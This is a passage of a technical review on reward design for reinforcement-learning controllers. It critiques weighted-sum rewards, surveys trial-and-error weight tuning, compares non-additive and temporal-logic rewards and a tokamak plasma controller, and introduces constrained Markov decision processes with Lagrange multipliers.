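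The absolute penalty produced sharp peaks in jerk, so Wang and colleagues preferred to add a penalty on accumulated error. Like the integral term of a PID controller, this penalty grows the longer an offset lasts. In one version, which starts accumulating error at step 125, the penalty for an offset of 0.27 m would reach about 0.46 per step by the end of the run. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) instead gives the learned controller its own integrator to operate and adjusts the reward accordingly.

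### The Industrial Benchmark

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, built a simulation with the difficulties they knew from gas and wind turbines at Siemens, though it does not model any real machine. The controller adjusts three quantities between 0 and 100, called velocity, gain and shift. Lowering velocity or gain reduces consumption but increases fatigue. The original reward is

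$$r = -\,\text{consumption} - 3 \times \text{fatigue}.$$

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, used the same simulation for a different task. The controller had to move the velocity from 50 to a setpoint of 70 and hold it there at low cost. All six authors work for Liveline Technologies, an industrial automation company that funded the study and has a commercial interest in such controllers.

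For this task, the published formulas support the team's complaint that the default reward encourages inaction. With a gain of 50 and a setpoint of 70, and leaving out a term that does not depend on velocity, the penalty per step is between 226 and 287 at a velocity of 50 but between 316 and 358 at a velocity of 70. Under the default reward, the controller should therefore stay where it starts. But in the original benchmark the setpoint is an outside load, like the demand on a power plant, and nothing requires the velocity to match it. The default reward therefore omits tracking altogether, rather than letting another requirement overshadow it. It also does not favour inaction in general, since the penalty at a velocity of zero is at least 564 per step, and Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best policy never settles at fixed values.

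#### The redesigned reward

The new reward adds a tracking term, with $e$ for the distance from the setpoint:

$$r = -\left[\left(\frac{e}{10}\right)^2 + 0.005 \times \text{consumption} + 0.005 \times \text{fatigue}\right].$$

The study rejects a plain sum because the unscaled terms differ too much in size, with about 4,900 for error and 400 for consumption. However, multiplying its new reward by 200 gives $-(2e^2 + \text{consumption} + \text{fatigue})$, which is the plain sum with the error term doubled. The only other difference is overall scale, which the training software standardised anyway. The figure of 4,900 is the squared error when the output is zero, or 70 squared. At the actual starting point, the squared error is 20 squared, or 400, the same as the figure for consumption.

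The balance then shifts as the velocity approaches the setpoint. The table keeps consumption at 400 to isolate the effect.

| Distance from setpoint | Error term | Consumption term | Error divided by consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 2 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 14.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 |

The study describes the two physical costs as tie-breakers, but one of them, consumption, is larger than the tracking-error term within about 14 units of the setpoint and 200 times larger at a distance of 1 unit.

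The controller can still track the setpoint, because a cost that it cannot change has no effect on its choices. Tracking depends instead on how much consumption falls for each unit of error, which is the $b$ of the offset derivation. At a velocity of 70 and a gain of 0, Hein and colleagues' formulas imply that running one unit slower saves about 2 units of cost after allowing for the extra fatigue. With a weight of 0.005, $b$ is about 0.01 and the best error is about half a unit. At a gain of 50, the saving is greater and the best error is about 2 units. The redesigned reward therefore favors fairly accurate tracking, even though the tracking term is tiny near the setpoint.

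#### Results over 50 training runs

The Liveline team trained SAC, TD3 and DDPG 50 times each. Each run had 10,000 random steps followed by 25,000 training steps, and the team then tested the controller once, for 200 steps. SAC's results varied widely. The TD3 and DDPG runs split into two groups, one that solved the task and one that ended with very low rewards. The team plotted this split but did not report a success rate.

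In one failed run, TD3 drove the output to 100. The error term alone gives a penalty of 9 per step there, compared with 4 for staying at the starting value and 0 at the setpoint. The reward for this outcome was far lower than for the alternatives, and TD3 still ended up there, so the weights cannot have caused the failure. The study also reports no training on the default reward or the plain sum, so it does not show how much the redesign helped.

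In its best runs, TD3 lowered the gain and raised the shift to their limits. The team then retuned a PID controller that used these settings and adjusted only the velocity.

| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID with gain and shift left alone | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 run | −204.92 |
| PID with TD3's settings | −203.46 |

The hybrid matched the best learned run without the risk of a failed run. Nearly all its advantage over plain PID must come from lower consumption and fatigue, since both controllers reached the setpoint. The velocity can change by at most 1 per step, so even the fastest climb from 50 to 70 takes 20 steps and adds 25 to 29 points of error. If the hybrid climbed at that rate and then held the setpoint, consumption and fatigue account for more than 85% of its total.

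The study concludes that learning works best as a tool for discovering settings, but a simple search would have found the same settings. Combining three values of gain and three of shift with the 100 PID tunings that the team tested anyway takes 900 simulations, or 180,000 steps, while TD3's 50 runs used 1.75 million steps.

TD3's shift setting may not even be a good one. Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best constant shift lies in a safe zone, which runs from about 55 to 61 for a setpoint of 70. TD3's setting drives the shift to 100, which by the published formulas eventually adds about 31 units of consumption at every step, compared with none in the middle of the zone.

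### How people choose weights

Papers seldom explain how the designers of a reward chose its weights. Knox and colleagues wrote to research teams to ask, and all eight that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a controller, looked at its behaviour and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for their 2023 paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

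The weights may come to suit one algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food and water in different corners, where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation was 0.07, so there was almost no relationship between the two rankings. One reward kept its agents fed for about 13,000 of 400,000 training steps with the first discount factor and about 94,000 with the second. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by people, correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from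 −0.08 to 0.25.

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning. In 53% of cases, the final reward did not describe the task, meaning that on at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for that reward was not the best way to stay fed. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on at least the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm.

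Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed and did not consider how the scores would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These scores seem sensibly ordered, but they let an agent at the water collect 0.3 at every step without ever eating. If it goes to the food, it will eventually get thirsty and have to walk back both hungry and thirsty, and a nine-step walk in that state loses as much reward as nine steps of eating earn. The best policy for this reward is therefore to drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state. Such effects are probably even harder to foresee in an industrial plant, since any plant is much more complex than the grid.

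Muslimani and colleagues (2025) propose a score meant to give designers feedback on a reward before they train anything. It measures how well the reward agrees with the judgement of an expert, who looks at pairs of runs and says which run in each pair is better. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward ranks the same way as the expert minus the share it ranks the opposite way, so it runs from −1 to 1. Eleven practitioners choosing between ready-made rewards picked the better one 41% more often when they had access to the score.

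Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, chose the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The usual weights differ greatly in size. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the agreement score. The researchers then trained controllers on the final weights.

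| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |

An average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points across five people is possible only if one person's weights succeeded almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. So four of the five trained practitioners made dozens of adjustments and ended up with a reward that did not work. The score seems to help, but the groups are very small, and the standard error shows that results still varied widely among those who had it.

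### Whether better tuning is enough

Most of the faults described so far have a known correction, so an engineer may argue that overshadowing only calls for more careful tuning. *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Xu, 2026) offers some support for this. It describes controllers trained to operate small jets on a cylinder in a simulated flow. The original controllers did poorly when the jets were far from the point where the flow separates from the surface. With a reshaped reward and richer information about the flow, the controller reduced drag by 8% to 34%, suppressed lift and vortices, and used less energy. The researchers made both changes together, so the improvement may not be due to the reward alone.

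The number of training runs needed for tuning grows quickly with the number of terms. Only the ratios between weights matter, so $k$ terms have $k-1$ weights to set. Testing every combination of $m$ values per weight takes $m^{k-1}$ training runs. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) train simulated human arms, and report in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* that each change to a reward can take 12 to 72 hours of training on a modern workstation. The table assumes five values per weight and 12 hours per run.

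| Terms in the reward | Training runs | Time on one workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 days |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5 days |
| 4 | 125 | 2 months |
| 6 | 3,125 | 4.3 years |
| 8 | 78,125 | 107 years |

These figures are for one run per setting. As the split in the TD3 results shows, an engineer cannot tell from a single failed run whether the weights or chance caused the failure. Five runs per setting would multiply every figure by five.

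Engineers adjust a few weights at a time rather than search a full grid, and a policy that takes the weights as an input can cover many settings in one training run. But even the 50 adjustments that the Lunar Lander participants made would take 25 days if each required a 12-hour training run, and most of those participants failed.

Using fewer reward terms also saves work. Selder and colleagues compared more than 500 trained policies on pointing, tracking and reaction tasks. A term for distance to the target was essential and a bonus for completing the task ensured success, but the effort term was optional. They recommend leaving it out unless the movements become unstable, and they warn that adding a penalty for each unwanted behaviour makes rewards too complicated. Leaving out the effort term works when its only purpose is to make movement smoother, but an engineer who has to limit a pump's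 energy use cannot drop it.

Much of the checking requires no training. An engineer can write down a few runs that everyone would rank the same way, such as a safe trip, a parked car and a crash, and calculate their returns by hand. This would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested. The same arithmetic shows why some penalties are hard to tune. If a violation must occur less than once in 100,000 steps, its penalty may need to be thousands of times larger than the everyday terms, and the learner will hardly ever encounter that penalty. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) tried engineered rewards for three behavioural requirements and proposed constraints as a more direct method. Other researchers keep a single reward but combine its terms in ways other than addition.

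## Rewards that combine requirements by rank or logic

When a reward adds up its terms, a high score on one requirement can make up for a low score on another. A designer can prevent this by combining the terms differently, while still keeping the reward a single number. Suppose each requirement gets a satisfaction score from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (fully met). One controller scores 0.9 on speed, 0.9 on comfort and 0.1 on distance, and another scores 0.6 on all three.

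| Rule | Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Preferred controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | Lopsided |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | Even |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Even |

A weighted mean scores the even controller above one that neglects distance only if distance has more than 37.5% of the weight. But three weights that add up to 100% cannot all exceed 37.5%, so a controller that neglects one of the other requirements will then score higher than the even one. With the geometric mean or the minimum, the even controller scores higher whichever requirement the other controller neglects.

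The rules also differ in which improvements they reward. For the lopsided controller, the mean rewards a small improvement equally on any requirement. The geometric mean rewards an improvement in distance nine times as much as the same improvement in speed. The minimum rewards only improvements in distance, so it gives the learner no signal about speed or comfort until distance has caught up.

The geometric mean is closely related to a sum. Its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the scores, so it ranks these controllers in the same order as the sum of their log scores. Taking logarithms penalizes low scores heavily.

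### Each step or the whole run

A designer also has to decide whether to combine the scores at each step or after averaging each one over the run. Suppose one controller alternates between scoring 1 for speed and 0 for smoothness and scoring the reverse, while another scores 0.4 on both at every step. If the reward is the minimum of the two scores at each step, the alternating controller averages 0 and the steady one 0.4. If the designer instead takes the minimum of the two averages, the alternating controller gets the higher result, 0.5 compared with 0.4.

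The right order depends on the requirement. A pump with a daily energy budget can run hard for an hour and then shut off, but a car that tailgates cannot make up for it by leaving a large gap later.

Taking the minimum across objectives at each step can also select the balanced policy from the earlier three-policy example, which no weighted sum would choose. If the policies earn their points evenly over the run, the balanced policy has the highest minimum at each step. A coin flip between the fast and smooth policies earns nothing, because each scores zero on one objective at every step. The per-step minimum is still an ordinary Markov reward. The theorem about weighted sums does not rule it out, because the resulting ranking of policies depends on more than their two separate returns.

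The return still adds these minima over time. In a run of 500 steps, one step with a score of 0 lowers the total by at most 0.2%, even if that step is a collision. A hard safety requirement also needs a minimum over time.

### Rewards from temporal-logic scores

In signal temporal logic, the robustness score of "always" is the lowest score at any moment of the run, and the score of "and" is the lowest among the requirements it joins. A designer can therefore join all the requirements into one formula and use its score as the reward for the run.

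One requirement at one moment then decides the whole score. Suppose a car's formula requires a safe gap, measured in metres, and gentle acceleration, measured in m/s². If the acceleration margin is 0.5, the gap margin could shrink from 40 to 1 without changing the score. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, propose averages instead, with all signals scaled to the same range. If every requirement is met, the score for $m$ requirements joined by "and" is

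$$\eta = \sqrt[m]{(1+\eta_1)(1+\eta_2)\cdots(1+\eta_m)} - 1.$$

If any requirement is violated, the score is the average over all requirements, with satisfied ones counted as zero. The sign therefore still shows whether the run met the formula, and improving any requirement raises the score of a successful run.

This rule penalizes a low score much less than the minimum does. It gives the lopsided controller 0.58 and the even one 0.60, and raising one of the lopsided controller's 0.9 scores to 1 would put it ahead. The rule also averages over time, so a violation of −0.5 at one of 500 moments scores only −0.001. Mehdipour and colleagues designed it for optimal control, not for reinforcement learning.

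Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that training on the average robustness of many runs creates another problem, because the average can favour a controller that breaks the requirement more often. A car that exceeds the safe distance by 4 m in half its runs and falls short of it by 1 m in the other half averages +1.5, while a car that exceeds it by 1 m every time averages only +1. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of meeting the formula instead.

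Bozkurt and colleagues also deal with the score's dependence on history. Some earlier methods add past states to the current one, but at ten steps a second, a requirement that spans 50 seconds could need 500 of them. Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the formula into an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, and give the learner the automaton's current stages and clock readings. To check that a car restores its gap within a second, for example, the automaton only has to record that the gap has dropped and how long ago. The reward comes from the automaton's progress, and a policy that earns the maximum total of 1 meets the formula with probability 1. In simulations, this approach learned faster than existing methods and more often met requirements that span long periods.

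*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses another way to give feedback during a run: it calculates the range in which the final score must lie. For instance, once a car's margin has fallen to 4 m, its final score for "always keep the safe distance" can be at most 4.

### Hierarchical reward shaping

Designers can rank requirements by importance. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) ranks safety requirements first, then target, then comfort. In its driving example, the car must not hit the walls (safety) and should complete a lap (target). The five comfort requirements concern the car's position on the track, minimum speed, maximum speed, steering angle and smooth commands.

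Each requirement gets a score $r$ from 0 to 1. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others fall gradually as the violation grows. The method combines them into a potential, a number that describes how good the current state is:

$$\Psi = r_{safe} + r_{safe}\,r_{target} + r_{safe}\,r_{target}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_{comfort,i}.$$

Suppose the target score is the share of the lap completed. At the start, the potential is 1 and comfort adds nothing. Halfway round, with every comfort requirement met, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4, and at the finish it reaches 7. Hitting the wall reduces it to 0.

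The learner receives the change in potential at every step, plus a base reward $R$ of 1 for reaching the target:

$$R' = R + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s).$$

The ranking is not strict, because high comfort can outweigh progress. A car halfway round the lap with full comfort scores has a potential of 4, while one that has completed 90% of the lap with comfort scores of 0.2 has a potential of 2.8. Berducci and colleagues rely instead on a theorem that adding changes in a potential to the reward does not alter which policy is optimal.

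That guarantee makes the comfort terms puzzling. Without discounting, the changes cancel along the run, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one. Comfort during the lap then has no effect on the total, and the base reward does not mention it either. The proof assumes no discounting, but the training used a discount factor of 0.99 on at least six of the eight tasks, according to *HPRS* and an earlier version, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021). With discounting, the changes add up to

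$$-\Psi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Psi_t + \gamma^{T-1}\Psi_T.$$

The learner therefore receives about 1% of the potential at every step, and comfort matters throughout the lap. If the code follows the published formula, the comfort terms influence the optimal policy only because the guarantee does not apply.

Berducci and colleagues trained ten controllers per reward on each task and tested each in 50 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that met both the safety and target requirements. The logic score is the minimum-based score of a whole run.

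| Task | Expert's reward | Sum, equal weights | Sum, falling weights | Logic score | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 78 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 87 |
| Lunar lander | 72 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker | 99 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 96 |
| Walker with obstacles | 29 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 85 |
| Driving | 74 | 69 | 75 | 32 | 73 |
| Following a vehicle | 97 | 73 | 81 | 12 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 | 73 | 7 | 0 | 90 |
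| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The hierarchical reward was the most reliable of the automatic methods. The logic score often produced controllers that were safe but didn't complete the task. On the humanoid, 99% of its runs were safe, but none reached the target. Weighted sums did well on the simpler tasks. Their weights were untuned, so the comparison shows little about what careful tuning could achieve. The experts' rewards are a better test of that. On average, they met both requirements in 81% of runs, compared with 87% for the hierarchical reward, but without the walker task with obstacles, the averages are 88% and 87%.

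An engineer may therefore be able to skip the search for weights and still get about as good a result as with an expert's reward, except on the humanoid. Berducci and colleagues' claim that their method is always within 5% of the best is true only of a combined score that includes comfort.

Ranking also does not settle conflicts between requirements of the same rank, because the method adds them together and one can still overshadow another. Berducci and colleagues tested this by training with and without the comfort terms. In the driving task, adding the terms raised the share of time below the maximum speed from 36% to 99% but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. In the car-following task, it lowered the share of time the car kept the minimum comfortable distance from 85% to 55%.

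The researchers also demonstrated driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars, which completed a lap and followed another vehicle. These demonstrations had no measured success rates.

### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, combine predicted returns instead of step rewards. Their Balanced Policy Gradient algorithm, an extension of DDPG, works as follows:

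1. Each objective receives a reward from 0 to 1 at every step.
2. The critic predicts a separate return for each objective. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a discounted average between 0 and 1, called its fulfillment.
3. A formula combines the fulfillments $f_1, \dots, f_n$ into one number.
4. Training shifts the policy towards actions that raise this number.

For objectives joined by "and", the formula uses a power mean,

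$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

with $p$ at or below zero. A value of 1 would give the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, and as it falls towards minus infinity, the minimum. To lower an objective's priority, the designer replaces its fulfillment $f$ with $(f+\delta)/(1+\delta)$. In the lunar lander task, fuel economy has a $\delta$ of 0.5, so a lander that wastes all its fuel still gets a third of full marks for fuel and can concentrate on landing.

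A high combined value guarantees a minimum for every objective. El Mabsout and colleagues say that with two objectives and $p=-2$, a value of 0.9 means that neither is below 0.38. Their own formula gives a stronger result:

$$\left(2\,(0.9^{-2}-1)+1\right)^{-1/2} \approx 0.83.$$

But this minimum applies to predicted averages. If a car gets a reward of 1 for each step at a safe distance and 0 for every other step, it can tailgate for 17% of the discounted time and still have a fulfillment of 0.83.

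#### The sample-efficiency claim

El Mabsout and colleagues claim their algorithm is up to 500% more sample-efficient than SAC, meaning it needs far fewer training steps to reach a given score. They show SAC's results only in a plot but give step counts for DDPG and CrossQ, a newer algorithm designed to learn from little data.

| Task and score to reach | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
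|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper, 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

The new algorithm was about six times as fast as DDPG, the method it extends, but only about twice as fast as CrossQ, a strong competitor. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that the new algorithm's final performance was lower.

Part of the gain comes from the objectives themselves. The standard reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, includes 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. The new formula requires every part of the robot to move forward, so standing still scores almost zero. After 48,000 training steps, the same algorithm averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward when trained with the formula and 750 without it. This is good evidence that the formula helped, but the formula also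 included each limb's speed, which the standard reward lacks. A weighted sum with the same information might have helped too.

Combining predictions also makes the method sensitive to errors in the critic, because overestimating a neglected objective makes it look less urgent. In a test that deliberately made the critic less stable, the average error reached 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a penalty for departing from the observed returns reduced the error to about 0.14, but the designer then has to choose its strength.

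### The tokamak controller

The best-known hardware test of non-additive rewards is a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks in simulation and ran them on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Each network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It had to control the plasma's current and shape and, in some experiments, meet other targets.

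The reward converts each error into a score from 0 to 1. It first merges related errors, such as those at points along the plasma's edge, and then combines the scores with a geometric mean or a function called SmoothMax. Degrave and colleagues chose these rules because they give the greatest incentive to improve the worst score while still rewarding the others. The learner receives a large penalty if it reaches a forbidden state, such as an excessive coil current.

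In a follow-up, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula for SmoothMax:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

This is a weighted mean in which the weights depend on the scores. If $\alpha$ is zero, it is an ordinary weighted mean. If $\alpha$ is strongly negative, low scores get most of the weight and the result is close to the lowest score. With equal base weights and an $\alpha$ of −5, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.128.

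With this formula, improving a good score can lower the combined score. If one of the 0.9 scores rises to 1, the combined score falls to 0.124, because the improved score now gets less weight and the bad one more. With $\alpha$ at −5, this happens to any score more than 0.2 above the combined value. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative $\alpha$ removes the incentive to improve the better scores. It can even create a slight incentive to make them worse.

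#### Results on the real tokamak

The table gives root-mean-square errors from the physical experiments. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable. An X-point is a place where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma's cross-section is zero. A snowflake configuration has two X-points close together.

| Experiment | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) | Further target |
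|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of shapes | 0.62 | 0.75 | |
| Tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 | Elongation of 1.9, error 0.018 |
| Plasma with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 | 1.3 | Triangularity of −0.8, error 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 | X-point positions, error 3.7 cm |

All five experiments met both aims on average, so a learned controller can satisfy several requirements at once on a demanding real plant. This counts against the claim that a single reward number makes that impossible. Degrave and colleagues do not report a controller trained on a weighted sum, so the results do not show that the way of combining scores was responsible. Some quantities also kept a steady offset, and the researchers warn that the controllers cannot guarantee against disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma.

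#### Stricter scores

Tracey and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making the reward stricter. The original reward gave a full score for an error of 0.5 cm and a score of 0.1 for 5 cm. The stricter reward gave a full score only for zero error and a score of 0.1 for 2.5 cm. A 2 cm error would therefore score about 0.55 under the original reward and 0.17 under the stricter one.

For a plasma that only had to hold its shape, the stricter scores cut the simulated shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. They then applied the stricter scale to the X-points of the snowflake, with these results in simulation:

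| Training | Current error (%) | Shape error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Strict scores from the start | 6.14 | 4.54 | 1.20 |
| Original, then strict | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Original, with the same extra training | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Using strict scores from the start made every error worse, including the one they were meant to reduce. Tracey and colleagues attribute this partly to the emphasis on the worst score. While the X-points were in the wrong place, the reward stayed low whatever else improved, so the learner received little guidance. Strict scores worked well once the controller had learned the basic task, although the other two errors may then have been slightly larger than with ordinary extra training.

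The gains carried over only partly to the real tokamak. For the simple shape, the controller trained on strict scores had a larger error (0.86 cm) than one trained on the original scores with the same updated software (0.70 cm). In the snowflake experiment, the X-point error fell from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment to 1.74 cm, but the plasma became unstable and was lost 0.58 seconds after the learned controller took over, a failure that an average X-point error does not reflect.

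Tracey and colleagues also gave the controller its average past error in current as an input, much like the integral term of a PID controller, and this considerably reduced the steady offset in simulation. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained one policy for another tokamak, DIII-D, randomly switching off 30% of its magnetic sensors in each run. The policy follows changing shapes without a backup controller for missing sensors. In simulation, its mean shape error was 2.01 cm on a shape it had not seen in training.

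### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as program code, as in Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. According to *Never too Prim to Swim* (2025), a study of underwater vehicles, Eureka's rewards led to better performance than human-written ones on various robot tasks. A better overall score can still hide a neglected requirement, as when Hopper earns 1,000 points for standing still. To judge such rewards, an engineer would need separate success rates for safety, target and comfort, like those Berducci and colleagues published.

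*ERFSL* (2026) addresses tasks with several objectives. It identifies incorrect code and unbalanced weights as problems when language models write rewards for complicated tasks. It therefore has the model design the reward terms and assign their weights separately, with feedback in words. This automates much of the trial and error, but the reward still depends on weights, and an engineer should check it by hand before training, just like a human-written one.

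### Setting the thresholds

Ranking requirements removes some weights but adds thresholds. If distance has strict priority over speed and no gap counts as large enough, a car should give up any amount of speed to gain another millimetre. Hierarchical shaping avoids this by giving the full score once a requirement is met, but someone has to choose that threshold. Its safety score also stays at 1 until a violation occurs, so it doesn't reward the car for keeping a margin for sensor errors.

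In hierarchical shaping, the score also depends on the value the designer sets as the worst case. If the worst possible speed shortfall is set at 10 m/s, a shortfall of 3 m/s scores 0.7. If it is set at 30 m/s, the same shortfall scores 0.9, and the learner gains less reward by correcting it. The choice of scale therefore implicitly weights the requirement.

Thresholds are still easier to justify than weights, because an engineer can often take them from a safety standard or a machine's data sheet. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses thresholds more directly for safety. It removes safety from the reward and imposes it as a constraint, and keeps hierarchical shaping only for the target and comfort requirements.

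## The view that requirements should be constraints and not rewards

A reactor engineer usually knows how hot the reactor may get, but not how many points of reward to deduct for each degree above that limit. A weighted sum requires that number, so the engineer has to guess it. Bloor and colleagues note that suitable penalties can be hard to find in process control, and that penalties do not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. Supporters of constrained reinforcement learning would let the engineer state the limit and have the training algorithm set the penalty.

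### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward $R(s,a)$ and adds costs $C_1, \dots, C_K$, each with a limit $d_k$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ its expected total of cost $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

For the reactor, the cost could be 1 at every step when the reactor is above the allowed temperature and 0 otherwise. The limit on cost then restricts how much time the reactor spends too hot.

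Most algorithms for this problem give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and combine everything in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right).$$

While the multipliers stay fixed, this is a weighted sum, and any standard algorithm can train on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$. But the multipliers do not stay fixed. Every so often the algorithm measures the costs and applies

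$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

Suppose the reactor is allowed to be too hot at most 2% of the time, the multiplier starts at 1, and the step size is 0.1 per percentage point.

| Update | Time too hot | Excess over the limit | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
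|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10 points | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 3 points | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1% | −1 point | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Training favours actions with a positive combined advantage, $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2.1 for output but adds 1 to the expected cost. Its combined advantage is +0.1 when the multiplier is 2 and −0.2 when it is 2.3, so the second update discourages it. If the reactor stays comfortably within its limit, the multiplier falls towards zero and the learner gains nothing by running cooler, whereas a fixed weight would keep rewarding further cooling.

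### The search for penalty weights in a navigation game

Early research on constrained learning mostly concerned safety, often with a single constraint. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues instead wanted to spare engineers the work of choosing reward weights. They did the research at the games company Ubisoft.

Roy and colleagues required a simulated character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Before trying constraints, they tested fixed penalties. They gave each penalty seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a controller for every combination.

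| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so the controllers met that requirement at all seven weights and still navigated well at weights up to 2. Lava, however, lies in the way, and when the character also had to avoid it, most controllers either walked through it or navigated badly. Only two pairs of weights succeeded, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1.

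Each combination of weights had one training run of 3 million steps, so some suitable combinations may have failed by chance. The sweep still shows how quickly the search becomes impractical, since its largest part used about a billion steps and produced nothing usable.

### Roy and colleagues' constrained method

Roy and colleagues restricted the costs to indicators, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The limit is then the share of time the behaviour is allowed, such as 1% for being in lava, and a designer can choose it without training a controller first. Some earlier researchers used arbitrary costs, so they had to train an unconstrained controller to find a sensible range of limits.

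They also had to stop the multipliers from growing without bound. To demonstrate the danger, they required the character never to touch the ground, which is impossible, and replaced this with a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. By then the ordinary multiplier had grown so large that the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Their remedy was to make all the weights share a total of 1:

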